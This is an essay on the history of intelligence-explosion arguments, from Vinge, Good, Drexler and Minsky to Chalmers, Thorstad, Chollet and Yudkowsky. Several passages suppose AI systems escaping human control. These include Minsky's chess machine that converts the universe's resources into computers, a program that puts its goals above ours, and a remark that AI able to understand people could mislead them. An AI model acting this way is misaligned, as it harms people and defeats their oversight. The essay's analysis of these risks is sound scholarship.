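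*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Good's ultraintelligent machine belongs only to the first route. Vinge suspected that improving people would be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems.

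Vinge expected the event within thirty years. A colleague had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for thirty years, so Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years from now.

The forecast rests on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and Vinge acknowledged that the target was uncertain. At a workshop in August 1992, some participants thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most accepted an estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Others thought that single neurons might compute far more than people generally believed, in which case computers might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. At Solomonoff's rate of one doubling every four years, closing a gap of a thousand would take forty years, and closing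 a gap of ten billion would take more than 130. Vinge conceded that if neurons were that powerful, there might never be a singularity. Hardware performance would instead level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement.

Vinge argues for speed by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a design by whether it survives in the world. People can test ideas in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Vinge argues that machines able to run such tests even faster would bring another change as large, perhaps within a month or two, or even a day or two. The analogy is suggestive, but mental tests rely on a picture of the world, and where that picture is wrong or incomplete, someone still has to do the experiment.

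The argument about prediction depends on a distinction between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is a human mind running very fast, while a strongly superhuman one differs in kind. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of dog thoughts, run at high speed, would ever add up to a human insight. He thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to the world after the singularity. Such minds might merge, copy parts of themselves and communicate far faster than speech, in which case the idea of a separate self would no longer apply.

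### Unpredictability and feedback

Vinge quoted Good's paragraph and wrote that it "captured the essence of the runaway". He also expected superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones, at shorter and shorter intervals, but his main claim doesn't depend on their doing so. In an interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, he defined the singularity as the creation of beings smarter than humans in every way, after which the world is "intrinsically unknowable" to people on this side of it. Good's claim is entirely about successors and doesn't require the result to be unknowable.

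Good's feedback is neither necessary nor sufficient to make the outcome unpredictable. Suppose that machines rapidly design better machines until they reach a physical limit on computing that engineers already know. This is Good's feedback, and people may be unable to follow any of the designs along the way, but they could have forecast where the process would end. Now suppose that biologists raise one generation of children with minds far beyond anyone else's, and that nobody, including those children, can find a way to go further. The new generation's science and politics might still baffle everybody else, even though there is no feedback.

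Evidence against one claim therefore doesn't refute the other. If better designs soon become too hard to find, Good is wrong about the explosion, but a single superhuman generation could still make the future unpredictable. Vinge is wrong about that unpredictability if people can understand minds far more capable than their own, but this wouldn't change how likely an explosion is.

Vinge found an earlier use of the word "singularity" in the mathematician Stan Ulam's recollection of von Neumann talking about accelerating technology and "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essential part of the singularity.

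### The 1998 symposium

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson says he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea because conversations about it tended to wander. Thirteen commented; Good and Drexler were invited but did not take part. Vinge replied to each commentator, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

The commentators most often attacked the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Vinge said in *Wired* in 1995 that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point" (quoted in Elon University's collection of predictions). Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all. He argued that people might still be able to understand a much more capable mind, because they can think abstractly and already have sciences of mind and computation. He complained that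 the word "unknowable" had stopped many intelligent people from thinking about what might come later.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it better. He suggested that people could predict a good deal from the values of whoever built the first superintelligence. That helps only if the machine has its builders' values, and Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could give it others. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, observed that prediction only means judging some futures more likely than others, and that the laws of physics already rule some out. In the open email discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hal Finney added that a butterfly doesn't know what a person is but sensibly flies away from one.

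Vinge conceded that he had no decisive argument and retreated to the milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be less knowable than progress in the past. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he had come to find another picture more plausible than before, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person's and draws on extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, found little to object to in the phrase "qualitatively less understandable" and moved on to the question of speed. The milder claim is hard to deny, but it implies only that the future will be harder to predict, so people could still plan for parts of it.

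The philosopher Max More doubted that machines with human-level intelligence would quickly produce much smarter ones. He noted that human researchers already have that level of intelligence and had not managed to raise it. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because even a very fast mind would have to wait for experiments, find money and work with slower people and companies. Vinge answered that faster simulation would probably make the transition extremely fast. He called speed a plausible side effect of superintelligence and argued for it mostly by analogy with past progress. He also said that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one.

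Hanson wanted more than an analogy. He objected that improvements get harder as the easy ones run out, and that faster calculation gives the economy a single jump in output but need not raise its growth rate afterwards. He also noted that growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in growth. Finney replied that computers still did only a small share of the world's thinking and might do most of it within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then, with computing power growing at its present rate, the economy might double every two years, which would be astonishing by historical standards, but he wasn't sure it was fast enough to match what Vinge had in mind.

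Vinge himself raised one of the more interesting objections. He imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why the singularity never came, citing a law he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which software effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same amount to software's effectiveness, and large software projects would keep failing because of their complexity. When he ranked his scenarios that September, he put a very abrupt transition first and a failure of this kind second.

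Vinge also suggested how to tell whether the Counterpoint or the singularity was more likely. If programmers kept engineering software by deterministic methods, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If the most powerful systems came from less predictable, more biological methods, the singularity was probably coming. Engineers now train the most capable AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so by his test the evidence has gone against the Counterpoint. The test does not show how abrupt the transition would be.

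On 16 September Hanson gave up trying to keep the discussion to Vinge's concept. He wrote that "singularity" seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. He added that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept, and that Vinge was unwilling to defend them. This was a little unfair to Vinge, who had at least offered his analogy with evolution. Solomonoff, who had written an equation for the speed thirteen years earlier, was not among the 34 people Hanson invited.

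## Drexler on automated engineering and abrupt transition

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is mainly about machines the size of molecules. It also discusses AI, because such machines would have an enormous number of parts and Drexler doubted that people would go on designing them unaided. In 1998, Max More objected to Vinge that even a very fast mind would have to wait for experiments, money and slower people. Drexler had already described factories that would remove much of this waiting.

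The book describes a physical route from a good design to power over the world, which Good's argument lacks. It also explains how rivalry between states would make the work hard to stop, and gives a reason to expect the change to be abrupt.

Drexler's 1989 text on AI and abrupt transition has not been identified, so this section takes its wording and arguments from dated texts written around the same time. One candidate is "Technologies of Danger and Wisdom", his chapter in *Directions and Implications of Advanced Computing*. Another is "Machines of Inner Space", which he wrote for Britannica's 1990 yearbook, according to Foresight Institute's *The First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology*. A further lead is the newsletter of the institute, which Drexler co-founded to prepare for such technologies. Its October 1988 issue, *Foresight Update No 4*, lists "AI Directions" as the subject of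 the next issue.

### Machines that build machines

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing huge numbers of smaller ones and letting them collide. Drexler's *molecular nanotechnology* would instead use tiny mechanical arms to bring reactive molecules together at chosen points, building objects to a plan that specifies where every atom goes. He called a machine that does this an *assembler*. He took living cells as evidence that it could work, since a ribosome is a molecular machine that builds proteins by following coded instructions. He expected engineers to begin with proteins and use them to build tougher machines, which would then build tougher ones still. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, a chapter from a 1991 book by Drexler and his co-authors, compares the result to an automated factory a million times smaller than usual and a million times faster.

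An assembler could also build another assembler. Drexler imagined one that copies itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. In ten hours, 36 doublings would turn one machine into more than 68 billion, if the raw materials lasted. Von Neumann had imagined a self-copying machine floating among an unlimited supply of ready-made parts, but Drexler's would need only atoms, which are fairly easy to obtain.

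Large products need not take much longer to build. Vetter (1994), in *10/21/94 Foresight Gathering*, reports an argument that Drexler gave to supporters of the institute. A robot arm can join two halves of an object the size of a bread box in about a second. Smaller arms can join the quarters into halves at least as quickly, because they move shorter distances, and so on down to single molecules. A hundred such stages take about a hundred seconds, however many molecules are involved. Vetter adds that this argument is greatly simplified.

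### Engineers that need not pass for human

In chapter 5 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler divides artificial intelligence into two kinds. *Social AI* deals with human minds and leads towards machines that can pass for people in conversation, as Turing's test requires. *Technical AI* deals with the physical world and leads towards automated engineering and science. Drexler thought technical AI would do more to speed up technology and might also be easier to achieve, since a machine that passes for human must imitate human knowledge and ways of thinking as well as being intelligent.

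Drexler's argument starts from a much narrower machine than Good's. Good's machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but only its skill at design contributes to the explosion. A program that designed better chips than any engineer but could not write a poem would not be ultraintelligent by Good's definition, though it could still help design the computers its successor runs on.

Drexler based his forecast of *automated engineering*, in which AI generates and tests designs with little human help, on tools that already existed. Engineers had first used computers as drawing boards, and later to calculate how a part would respond to heat or stress, so they could discard a bad design without building it. Chip designers went further with *silicon compilers*, programs that turned a description of what a chip should do into a detailed layout with almost no human help. All these tools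 relied on knowledge that people had laboriously coded, and they didn't learn from one job to the next. Drexler thought that EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules of thumb, showed a way past this limit. He expected software eventually to produce bold new designs by itself, and he didn't think it mattered whether people called that intelligence.

Automated engineering is a search in which software varies a design, tests the variants in simulation, and keeps the best. This works well where engineers know the relevant physics and can calculate its effects, as they largely can for a bridge, but badly where the simulation leaves out something important. Drexler argued that molecular machines needed engineering more than new science, and the magazine COMPUTE! (1987) found this convincing. But engineers can know the laws that govern atoms without being able to calculate what a billion of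 them will do, and much of engineering is trial and error.

### How AI and assemblers would speed each other

AI would help people build assemblers by doing design work too complicated for humans. In *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, a talk on what molecular machines might do for medicine, Drexler described how he introduced this idea to audiences. He started with the usual forecasts of space travel, in which people are only getting a foothold in space by the middle of the twenty-first century. He then pointed out that these forecasts ignored robotics and automated engineering, and mentioned the almost one billion dollars going into the Strategic Computing Initiative, an American military programme for AI. He admitted that he did this partly to make his listeners more receptive before he discussed nanotechnology.

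Assemblers would help AI in return by building smaller and faster computers. Drexler estimated how fast a machine with a brain-like structure might think. Signals travel along nerves at less than 100 metres per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. The speed difference between electronic switches and synapses, the junctions between neurons, was even larger, but he used the smaller ratio because signal speed would set the limit. At a million times human speed, a year of thought would take about half a minute.

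Good had relied on much the same ratio in the 1960s, and in both cases it leaves open how anyone would make the hardware think. As a fallback, Drexler proposed that molecular machines could examine a brain in enough detail for engineers to copy its structure, even if programmers never understood intelligence. This route to AI depends less on a theory of thinking but much more on assemblers.

Together, the two technologies would form a feedback loop. Automated engineers would design better computers and AI software, assemblers would build the computers, and the improved AI would design the next generation. In Solomonoff's equations, research leads to more hardware through a falling price, and Drexler at least explains what would make that price fall. But he doesn't estimate how much harder each improvement would be to find than the last, so his account can't show that the loop would keep accelerating.

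### Designs that wait for tools

Drexler's most original argument for an abrupt transition rests on what he called *design-ahead*. Engineers who know what an assembler could do can design things for it to build before anyone has one. If they finish ten good designs a year for twenty years, none will affect the world until the first capable assembler starts work, and then all 200 will become products at about the same time. This argument doesn't require the loop, because the change is abrupt even if the engineers never think any faster.

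Ordinary technologies rarely arrive like this, because designers depend on the tools and prototypes of the day. The Wright brothers learned to design aircraft by flying them, and could not have designed a jet airliner before the jet engine was invented. One exception is a mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage designed in the 1840s but never managed to build. In 1991 the Science Museum in London completed its calculating section from his drawings, and it worked after the builders corrected some mistakes in them. A stock of 200 untested designs would contain many such mistakes, and later designs might rely on earlier ones that were wrong.

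Someone would also have to pay for designs that nobody can use for twenty years. Automated engineering makes these speculative designs easier to fund by making them cheap to produce.

The argument also depends on the first useful assembler being very capable. If early versions could handle only a few materials, the designs prepared in advance would become practical in batches over years. Drexler himself gave some support to this more gradual picture. According to Vetter, at the 1994 meeting he proposed a self-copying assembler with about a hundred moving parts as an intermediate goal, and he expected useful drugs and catalysts before the full technology arrived.

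An abrupt change need not be a surprise. A columnist in the science fiction magazine Analog, writing about a conference where Drexler gave the opening keynote, was fairly calm about the implications of his work. Nobody had foreseen the industrial or computer revolutions in time to prepare, the columnist wrote, but this time people might have decades to think about the problems. The extra time is an advantage only if they use it to agree on something. Design-ahead also gives institutions a warning they could act on, because they can see a growing stock of designs but not a machine's future insights.

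Drexler's 1994 talk included a different and weaker argument. He listed a series of stages, each much shorter than the one before, from the long age of bacteria through the age of mammals to the century or so of organised technological development. Vetter summarises the conclusion as a possible "super-abrupt" singularity. Such lists depend heavily on who chooses the milestones. Someone living in the latest stage will find recent events more important and divide them more finely, which makes the last stages look short.

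### What states would do with them

Chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation* warns that self-copying machines might escape and consume living things. Drexler called this possibility "gray goo", and he is still best known for it. He was at least as worried about deliberate use of the technology. A state with assemblers and automated engineers could quickly design new weapons and produce them in quantity. The military balance between states depends on arsenals that take decades to build, so such a state could upset it before anyone had time to respond.

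In the 1994 talk, Drexler described a manufacturing system weighing about one kilogram that would make a kilogram of products every hour from 1.6 kilograms of liquid feedstock and some air. If it could copy itself at that rate, one system would become nearly 17 million in a day. Making them would take about 27,000 tonnes of feedstock, roughly what two or three long coal trains carry. A large state could supply that much, so the estimate depends almost entirely on whether anybody can build the first system.

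Drexler also worried that these technologies would concentrate power, which is a separate concern from losing control of the machines. He thought they would be more useful to a government than nuclear weapons, because a bomb can only destroy, whereas molecular machines and AI could spy on people and police them. Rulers have needed their subjects as workers and soldiers, which has given the subjects some bargaining power. A government with automated factories and police could manage without them.

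Earlier writers had also considered rivalry between states. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes Cade, who argued in 1966 that a nation led by a superhuman machine would rise to world domination, so the other major nations would eventually have to hand over control to machines of their own or submit. Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus*, from the same year, describes a similar race. Cade's machine wins by giving better advice but relies on the nation's existing industry and army to act on it, whereas in Drexler's account the new technology also provides the industry.

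By 1989 Drexler was using rivalry between countries to recruit people. According to Foresight Institute's *1989*, 150 invited participants attended the first Foresight conference that October, including a delegation from Japan, whose government had already made molecular engineering a national priority. Drexler opened by telling them that the United States "must join in or risk being left behind". The fear of being left behind, which makes a race dangerous, also helps persuade people to join it. Others at the conference discussed how to control self-copying systems, and Arthur Kantrowitz argued that the research should stay open and unclassified.

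The danger is clearer in later texts. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, another chapter of the 1991 book, contains a scenario in which friendly countries quarrel over trade, commercial secrecy leads to military secrecy, and advanced nanotechnology first appears amid military rivalry. According to Vetter, Drexler said in 1994 that development by several competing countries could be very risky. He leaned towards open cooperation, partly to make sure of being on the winning side.

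The record of the 1989 conference therefore supports two parts of Drexler's contribution, the self-copying factory and the competition between states. The institute's account, which draws heavily on its newsletter from that December, mentions neither AI that designs its successors nor an abrupt transition. The evidence for those two ideas is in the 1986 book.

### The objection from chemistry

Chemists mainly objected that atoms cannot be handled like bricks, because they attract and repel their neighbours, react with things they are not supposed to, and are kept moving by heat. Garfinkel (1990), a journalist who had studied chemistry at MIT, challenged the technical basis of nanotechnology in a four-part debate with Drexler in the *Whole Earth Review*. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, later argued that an assembler's fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit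 into the space where they had to work and too sticky to let go of what they were holding. A later edition of *Engines of Creation* includes letters from that dispute.

Drexler replied that assemblers would not pick up loose atoms with fingers. They would hold a reactive molecule in the right place and let an ordinary chemical reaction do the rest, much as enzymes do. To the worry about heat he had a numerical answer. The typical distance that heat displaces the tip of an arm is

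*d* = √(*kT*/*s*)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature and *s* is the stiffness of the arm. Vetter reports that Drexler considered a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre quite achievable. At room temperature this gives about 0.02 nanometres, or roughly an eighth of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. The assembler design he presented in 1989 allowed up to 0.04.

This is a good answer to the claim that an arm could not aim, but it doesn't show that a suitable reaction exists for every step of building an assembler, or that the arm's other atoms would keep out of the way. Ribosomes don't show this either, because building proteins in water with soft molecular machines is very different from building diamond with rigid ones.

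Nobody has yet built a molecular assembler, which would settle whether one is feasible. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, wrote that atomically precise manufacturing did not exist and might not be feasible. The Foresight Institute, looking back after forty years, points to Nobel Prizes for artificial molecular machines but describes self-reproducing systems as not yet achieved. In 1987 Drexler expected the breakthrough in about twenty years, give or take a decade or two, which puts the end of his range at about 2027.

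### The argument without assemblers

The absence of assemblers most weakens the argument's step from design to physical power. An AI system with a brilliant design for a weapon or a new computer would have to get it made in an ordinary factory, from materials that have to be mined and shipped. More's objection about waiting then applies almost in full. The speed estimate is also weaker, because it assumed a brain-sized machine that only assemblers could make.

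Technical AI survives, since neither the definition nor the loop mentions molecules. Automated engineers could still improve chips and write better AI software.

A modified version of Drexler's design-ahead argument applies to software. Drexler imagined designs being finished before the tools to build them existed. With software the order is reversed, because millions of chips are already installed and can run a new design as soon as it is finished. This is a decent reason to expect some abrupt changes inside computers. It is much weaker evidence about how quickly those changes would affect anything outside, and existing chips, unlike assemblers, don't make copies of themselves.

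Drexler had expected nanotechnology to arrive before advanced AI. When sceptics at the 1994 meeting compared nanotechnology to the disappointing history of AI, he answered that AI still had to solve fundamental scientific questions, such as what intelligence is, whereas nanotechnology needed only engineering. That was reasonable at the time. AI researchers have since built very capable systems without agreeing on what intelligence is, apparently because they had a method that improved steadily with more money. Nobody has built an assembler, even though nanotechnology had the clearer goal.

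Drexler's forecast about design software has done better, though not as well as his admirers suggest. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, written about twenty years after the first conference, judges it so accurate that people take the result for granted. That is fair for software that calculates, checks and fills in details. But Drexler's argument depended on software that generates new designs with little help, and that part of the forecast was still largely unfulfilled when the institute made this claim.

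Technical AI also did not stay separate from social AI. Engineers trained the leading systems on vast amounts of human writing, and the same model that helps design software can discuss a user's divorce. Drexler's distinction still helps show how little the explosion argument requires machines to resemble people, but it is less useful as a prediction of what the machines would be like. This matters because a system that understands people is better placed to mislead them. Drexler has since revised his picture. In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued for rethinking superintelligence in light of the AI systems that people had actually built.

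### De Garis and Minsky

Hugo de Garis also raised the consequences of advanced AI at the end of the 1980s, in "What If AI Succeeds? The Rise of the Twenty-First Century Artilect", published in the summer 1989 issue of *AI Magazine* (AAAI, 1989, contents list). "Artilect" is short for artificial intellect. De Garis's title focuses on the artificial mind itself, while Drexler's book focuses on a new way of making things, with AI as its most important aid. De Garis also had a different audience, since the magazine belongs to AAAI, the main American association for AI researchers. The same issue included the second part of an article on how far expert systems could go, so its readers could find both modest and extravagant expectations for the field.

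Drexler had a direct connection to AI research through Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders. Minsky wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, where he said that among earlier inventions, only language and writing had affected thought as much as AI might. He also advised the Foresight Institute and chaired Drexler's doctoral committee. In the 2018 talk, Drexler recalled that he and Minsky had discussed AI safety around 1990 and that Minsky had told him to write up the ideas.

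In his 1983 afterword to Vinge's novel *True Names*, quoted in Muehlhauser's *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s*, Minsky had already warned against designing goal-seeking programs that make themselves more and more powerful. He thought the slightest careless accident might lead such a program to put its goals ahead of ours.

Muehlhauser also quotes a 2015 recollection by Drexler, who wrote that his concerns about governing AI went back to about 1977 and that a conversation with Minsky around 1990 had sharpened them. Minsky remarked that for a baby, learning a language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water. In the same way, a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of converting the universe's resources into computers. Drexler published this recollection about 25 years after the conversation, so it is better evidence of the idea than of Minsky's exact words, but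 it fits what Minsky had published in 1983.

The chess machine is a purely technical AI. Its task does not involve human minds and it could not pass for a person, yet people would be in its way. It would be dangerous only if it pursued perfect play without limit and could act in the world beyond the board. A program with neither trait can play excellent chess safely. An automated engineer in charge of a factory would already be able to act in the physical world.

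## Whether better designers keep producing better designs

Good's argument depends on a long series of machines, each a better designer than the last, but he defended only the first step. In 2010 Chalmers set the argument out as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion could say which premise was false. He thought one assumption was more open to doubt than the rest, and in a 2012 reply to his commentators he expressed "a mild disappointment" that none of them had concentrated on it.

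### AI, AI+ and AI++

Chalmers uses *AI* to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and *AI+* to mean one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that people will build AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++.

He allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step. He also adds the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. If governments outlaw the research and nobody ever builds AI+, that therefore doesn't count against his argument.

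He gives two main reasons to expect AI. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. And if the brain is a machine, engineers could in principle copy it.

To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers needs an *extendible method*, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction doesn't qualify, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron may not qualify either, because a more accurate copy of an average brain is still average. Chalmers thinks ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution would all qualify.

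The computer scientist Toby Walsh disputed this in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He saw no reason to expect quick improvements to learning algorithms, since progress on them had been neither fast nor easy. He wrote that deep learning had made computers better at recognising speech and objects, but that this had not improved deep learning itself, which people had done with their own intelligence.

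Walsh's remark about deep learning doesn't undermine this step of the argument, because Chalmers expects people to extend the method that produced AI. It is a better objection to the step from AI+ to AI++, where machines have to make the improvements. His doubt about speed now looks weaker, because researchers have since found that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as it gets more data, more computing power and a larger network. This is a fairly clear example of an extendible method. Thorstad notes, however, that the errors fall by less than proportionality would require.

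### The proportionality thesis

The step from AI+ to AI++ works by repetition. People make a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine makes another that exceeds it by at least as large a ratio, and so on until machines are far more intelligent than people. This step depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence, "or increases of a certain sort", always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

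Suppose the best human designers score 100 and build a machine that scores 110. If the thesis holds, a designer who is ten per cent better can build a machine that is ten per cent better, so the next machine scores 121. The 49th scores more than 10,000, over a hundred times the human score.

If each gain is instead half the one before, the chain stalls, because gains of 10, 5, 2.5 points and so on never total more than 20. Good's definition does not rule this out. Chalmers gives much the same series, in percentages, as one way his thesis might fail. Walsh raised the same possibility in a passage that Roman Yampolskiy quotes in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017).

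If each gain is the same fraction of the one before, that fraction determines where improvement levels off. The total gain is the first gain divided by one minus the fraction. With a first gain of 10 points and a fraction of 0.9, the gains add up to 100 points, and the best machine is about twice as good as the best human designer. With a fraction of 0.99, they add up to 1,000 points.

Gains can also shrink towards nothing without creating a ceiling. If the first gain is 10 points, the second half of that, the third a third, the fourth a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit. But it takes 12,367 machines to add the first 100 points, so the lack of a ceiling would matter little in practice. Showing that returns diminish therefore does not show that machines would stall near the human level, because that depends on how steeply the returns fall.

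Chalmers offers little evidence that the returns to greater design ability fall slowly. He suggests that a ten per cent increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to a larger increase in the next generation. His example is Turing, whose design ability he considers only slightly greater than an average person's. Turing nevertheless helped to produce the computer, while the average person produced nothing of importance.

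### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad objects to the Turing example on two grounds. First, it comes from the infancy of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so it can't show that the thesis would hold through a long series of improvements. Second, the example relies on confusing intelligence with the ability to design things, since many people may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

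Thorstad is right about the Turing example, and without it the proportionality thesis has almost no direct support. Chalmers could not rescue the example by limiting it to design ability, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was not small. The thesis itself is less damaged. It refers to "increases of a certain sort", a phrase Thorstad omits when he quotes it, so Chalmers can limit the thesis to increases in design ability.

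Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. An inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving at the same rate only because companies spent much more on research. Thorstad accepts that machines would handle large bodies of knowledge better than people do, but he doubts that this would help enough, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

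All these figures measure progress per unit of effort. Chalmers's thesis is about the best system a designer can make, and he argues separately for speed, saying that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain. Harder ideas might therefore make each generation take longer without preventing it from designing a better one. This defence is limited, because what a designer can make depends partly on how long it has. If each generation took a century, the thesis would still hold, but there would be no explosion in any ordinary sense.

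Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. A program can become at most ten times faster if a tenth of its running time can't be reduced. Improving hardware involves mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that they would all become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Chalmers's wording lets him count a shortage of resources as a defeater, though he admits that the line is blurry, because a shortage might instead mean that the designer never had the ability. If every shortage counts as a defeater, the claim that superintelligence will arrive absent defeaters becomes easy to defend, but it no longer gives much reason to expect superintelligence. Chalmers says openly that defeaters need their own assessment, but bottlenecks are a much bigger part of that assessment than his short treatment of them suggests.

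Physical limits are the weakest of Thorstad's objections to the thesis. Thorstad points out that transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them. Chalmers accepts that physics sets a limit somewhere, but his argument requires only that the limit be far above human intelligence, and he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach that limit. Thorstad's examples show that one way of improving chips is running out, but they are weak evidence about how intelligent a machine could be.

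### Whether intelligence has one scale

The numerical examples all assume that intelligence has a score. Thorstad accepts this for the sake of argument but asks what the score means when it becomes very large. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he thinks few people would believe. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

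This evidence is about how performance responds to hardware, while the proportionality thesis is about how design ability responds to intelligence. Chalmers doesn't rely on hardware trends and thinks software is the main obstacle to AI.

Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points as that opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as many. A program whose rating rises steadily is therefore improving linearly in rating but exponentially in the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) attributes this general point to Walsh, who used it to argue against the singularity. The same point means that a straight line on a chart doesn't prove that progress is modest.

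Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, so he restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitions. This restriction doesn't help much, because few people have any intuition about what it would mean to be twice as intelligent as Einstein.

His better answer replaces intelligence with some ability *G*. He supposes that a system with more *G* can create systems with proportionately more *G*, and that a large enough increase in *G* always brings some increase in another ability, *H*, that people care about. *G* might be programming and *H* a kind of scientific reasoning. If people can build systems with more *G* than they have themselves, then both *G* and *H* explode.

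An explosion could then be as narrow as Drexler's technical AI, producing machines that are extremely good at programming but no better at diplomacy. Chalmers answers that they wouldn't need to be good at diplomacy if they could build other machines that were. He leaves open how strongly such abilities are correlated.

Even programming ability needs a unit of measurement, and recent models have mostly used one that is easier to measure than intelligence. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that these models often track how much research labour AI can supply from a given amount of computing power. He calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and thinks it may be a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Nobody using such a model has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

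### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded.

Chollet held that intelligence depends on the body and surroundings it works in. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company do not acquire language. He said most of what people can do comes from books, tools and one another, so improving only the brain is like speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. If brainpower alone were decisive, he argued, the people with the highest IQs would be solving problems that everyone thought unsolvable and taking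 over the world.

He also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that most of those possible problems come from worlds without any pattern, in which the past is no guide to the future. His example was a simple rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

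(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives the next toss a five-sixths probability of heads. It can learn any fixed bias, and it loses very little accuracy if the coin is fair. A person can learn more, because they will also notice if a coin strictly alternates. Some learners are therefore more general than others in the world as it is, which answers the theorem.

Yudkowsky's reply about high IQs is nearly as good. Human brains all have much the same design, size and speed, so comparing them reveals little about a mind a hundred times larger or a million times faster. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but nobody should have inferred from this that humans would never reach the Moon. The reply removes Chollet's reason for expecting a limit, but it gives no reason to expect the chain to continue.

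Yudkowsky's main example on the need for experience was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. It shows that "some experience" need not mean decades of it. But Go has fixed rules, its games take little computing to play, and the final position shows who won. A machine designing its successor may have to train each candidate at great expense, and no fixed rule determines whether the candidate is better, so somebody has to judge.

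Chollet also argued from the example of science, a self-improving system in which better instruments and theories help researchers make further discoveries. He judged that physics nevertheless advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before. In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he accepts that self-improvement is real but says that speeding up one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. He adds that the rising number of scientific papers measures the resources science consumes. If he is right, science has progressed at a steady rate despite an enormous increase in effort.

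Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science. He blamed human bureaucracies and noted that every new scientist has to learn the subject from the beginning, whereas a machine could copy what it knows. He cited the world economy as evidence that real systems can grow exponentially. He also imagined AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster but used the same computers, and guessed that they might make progress fifty times faster.

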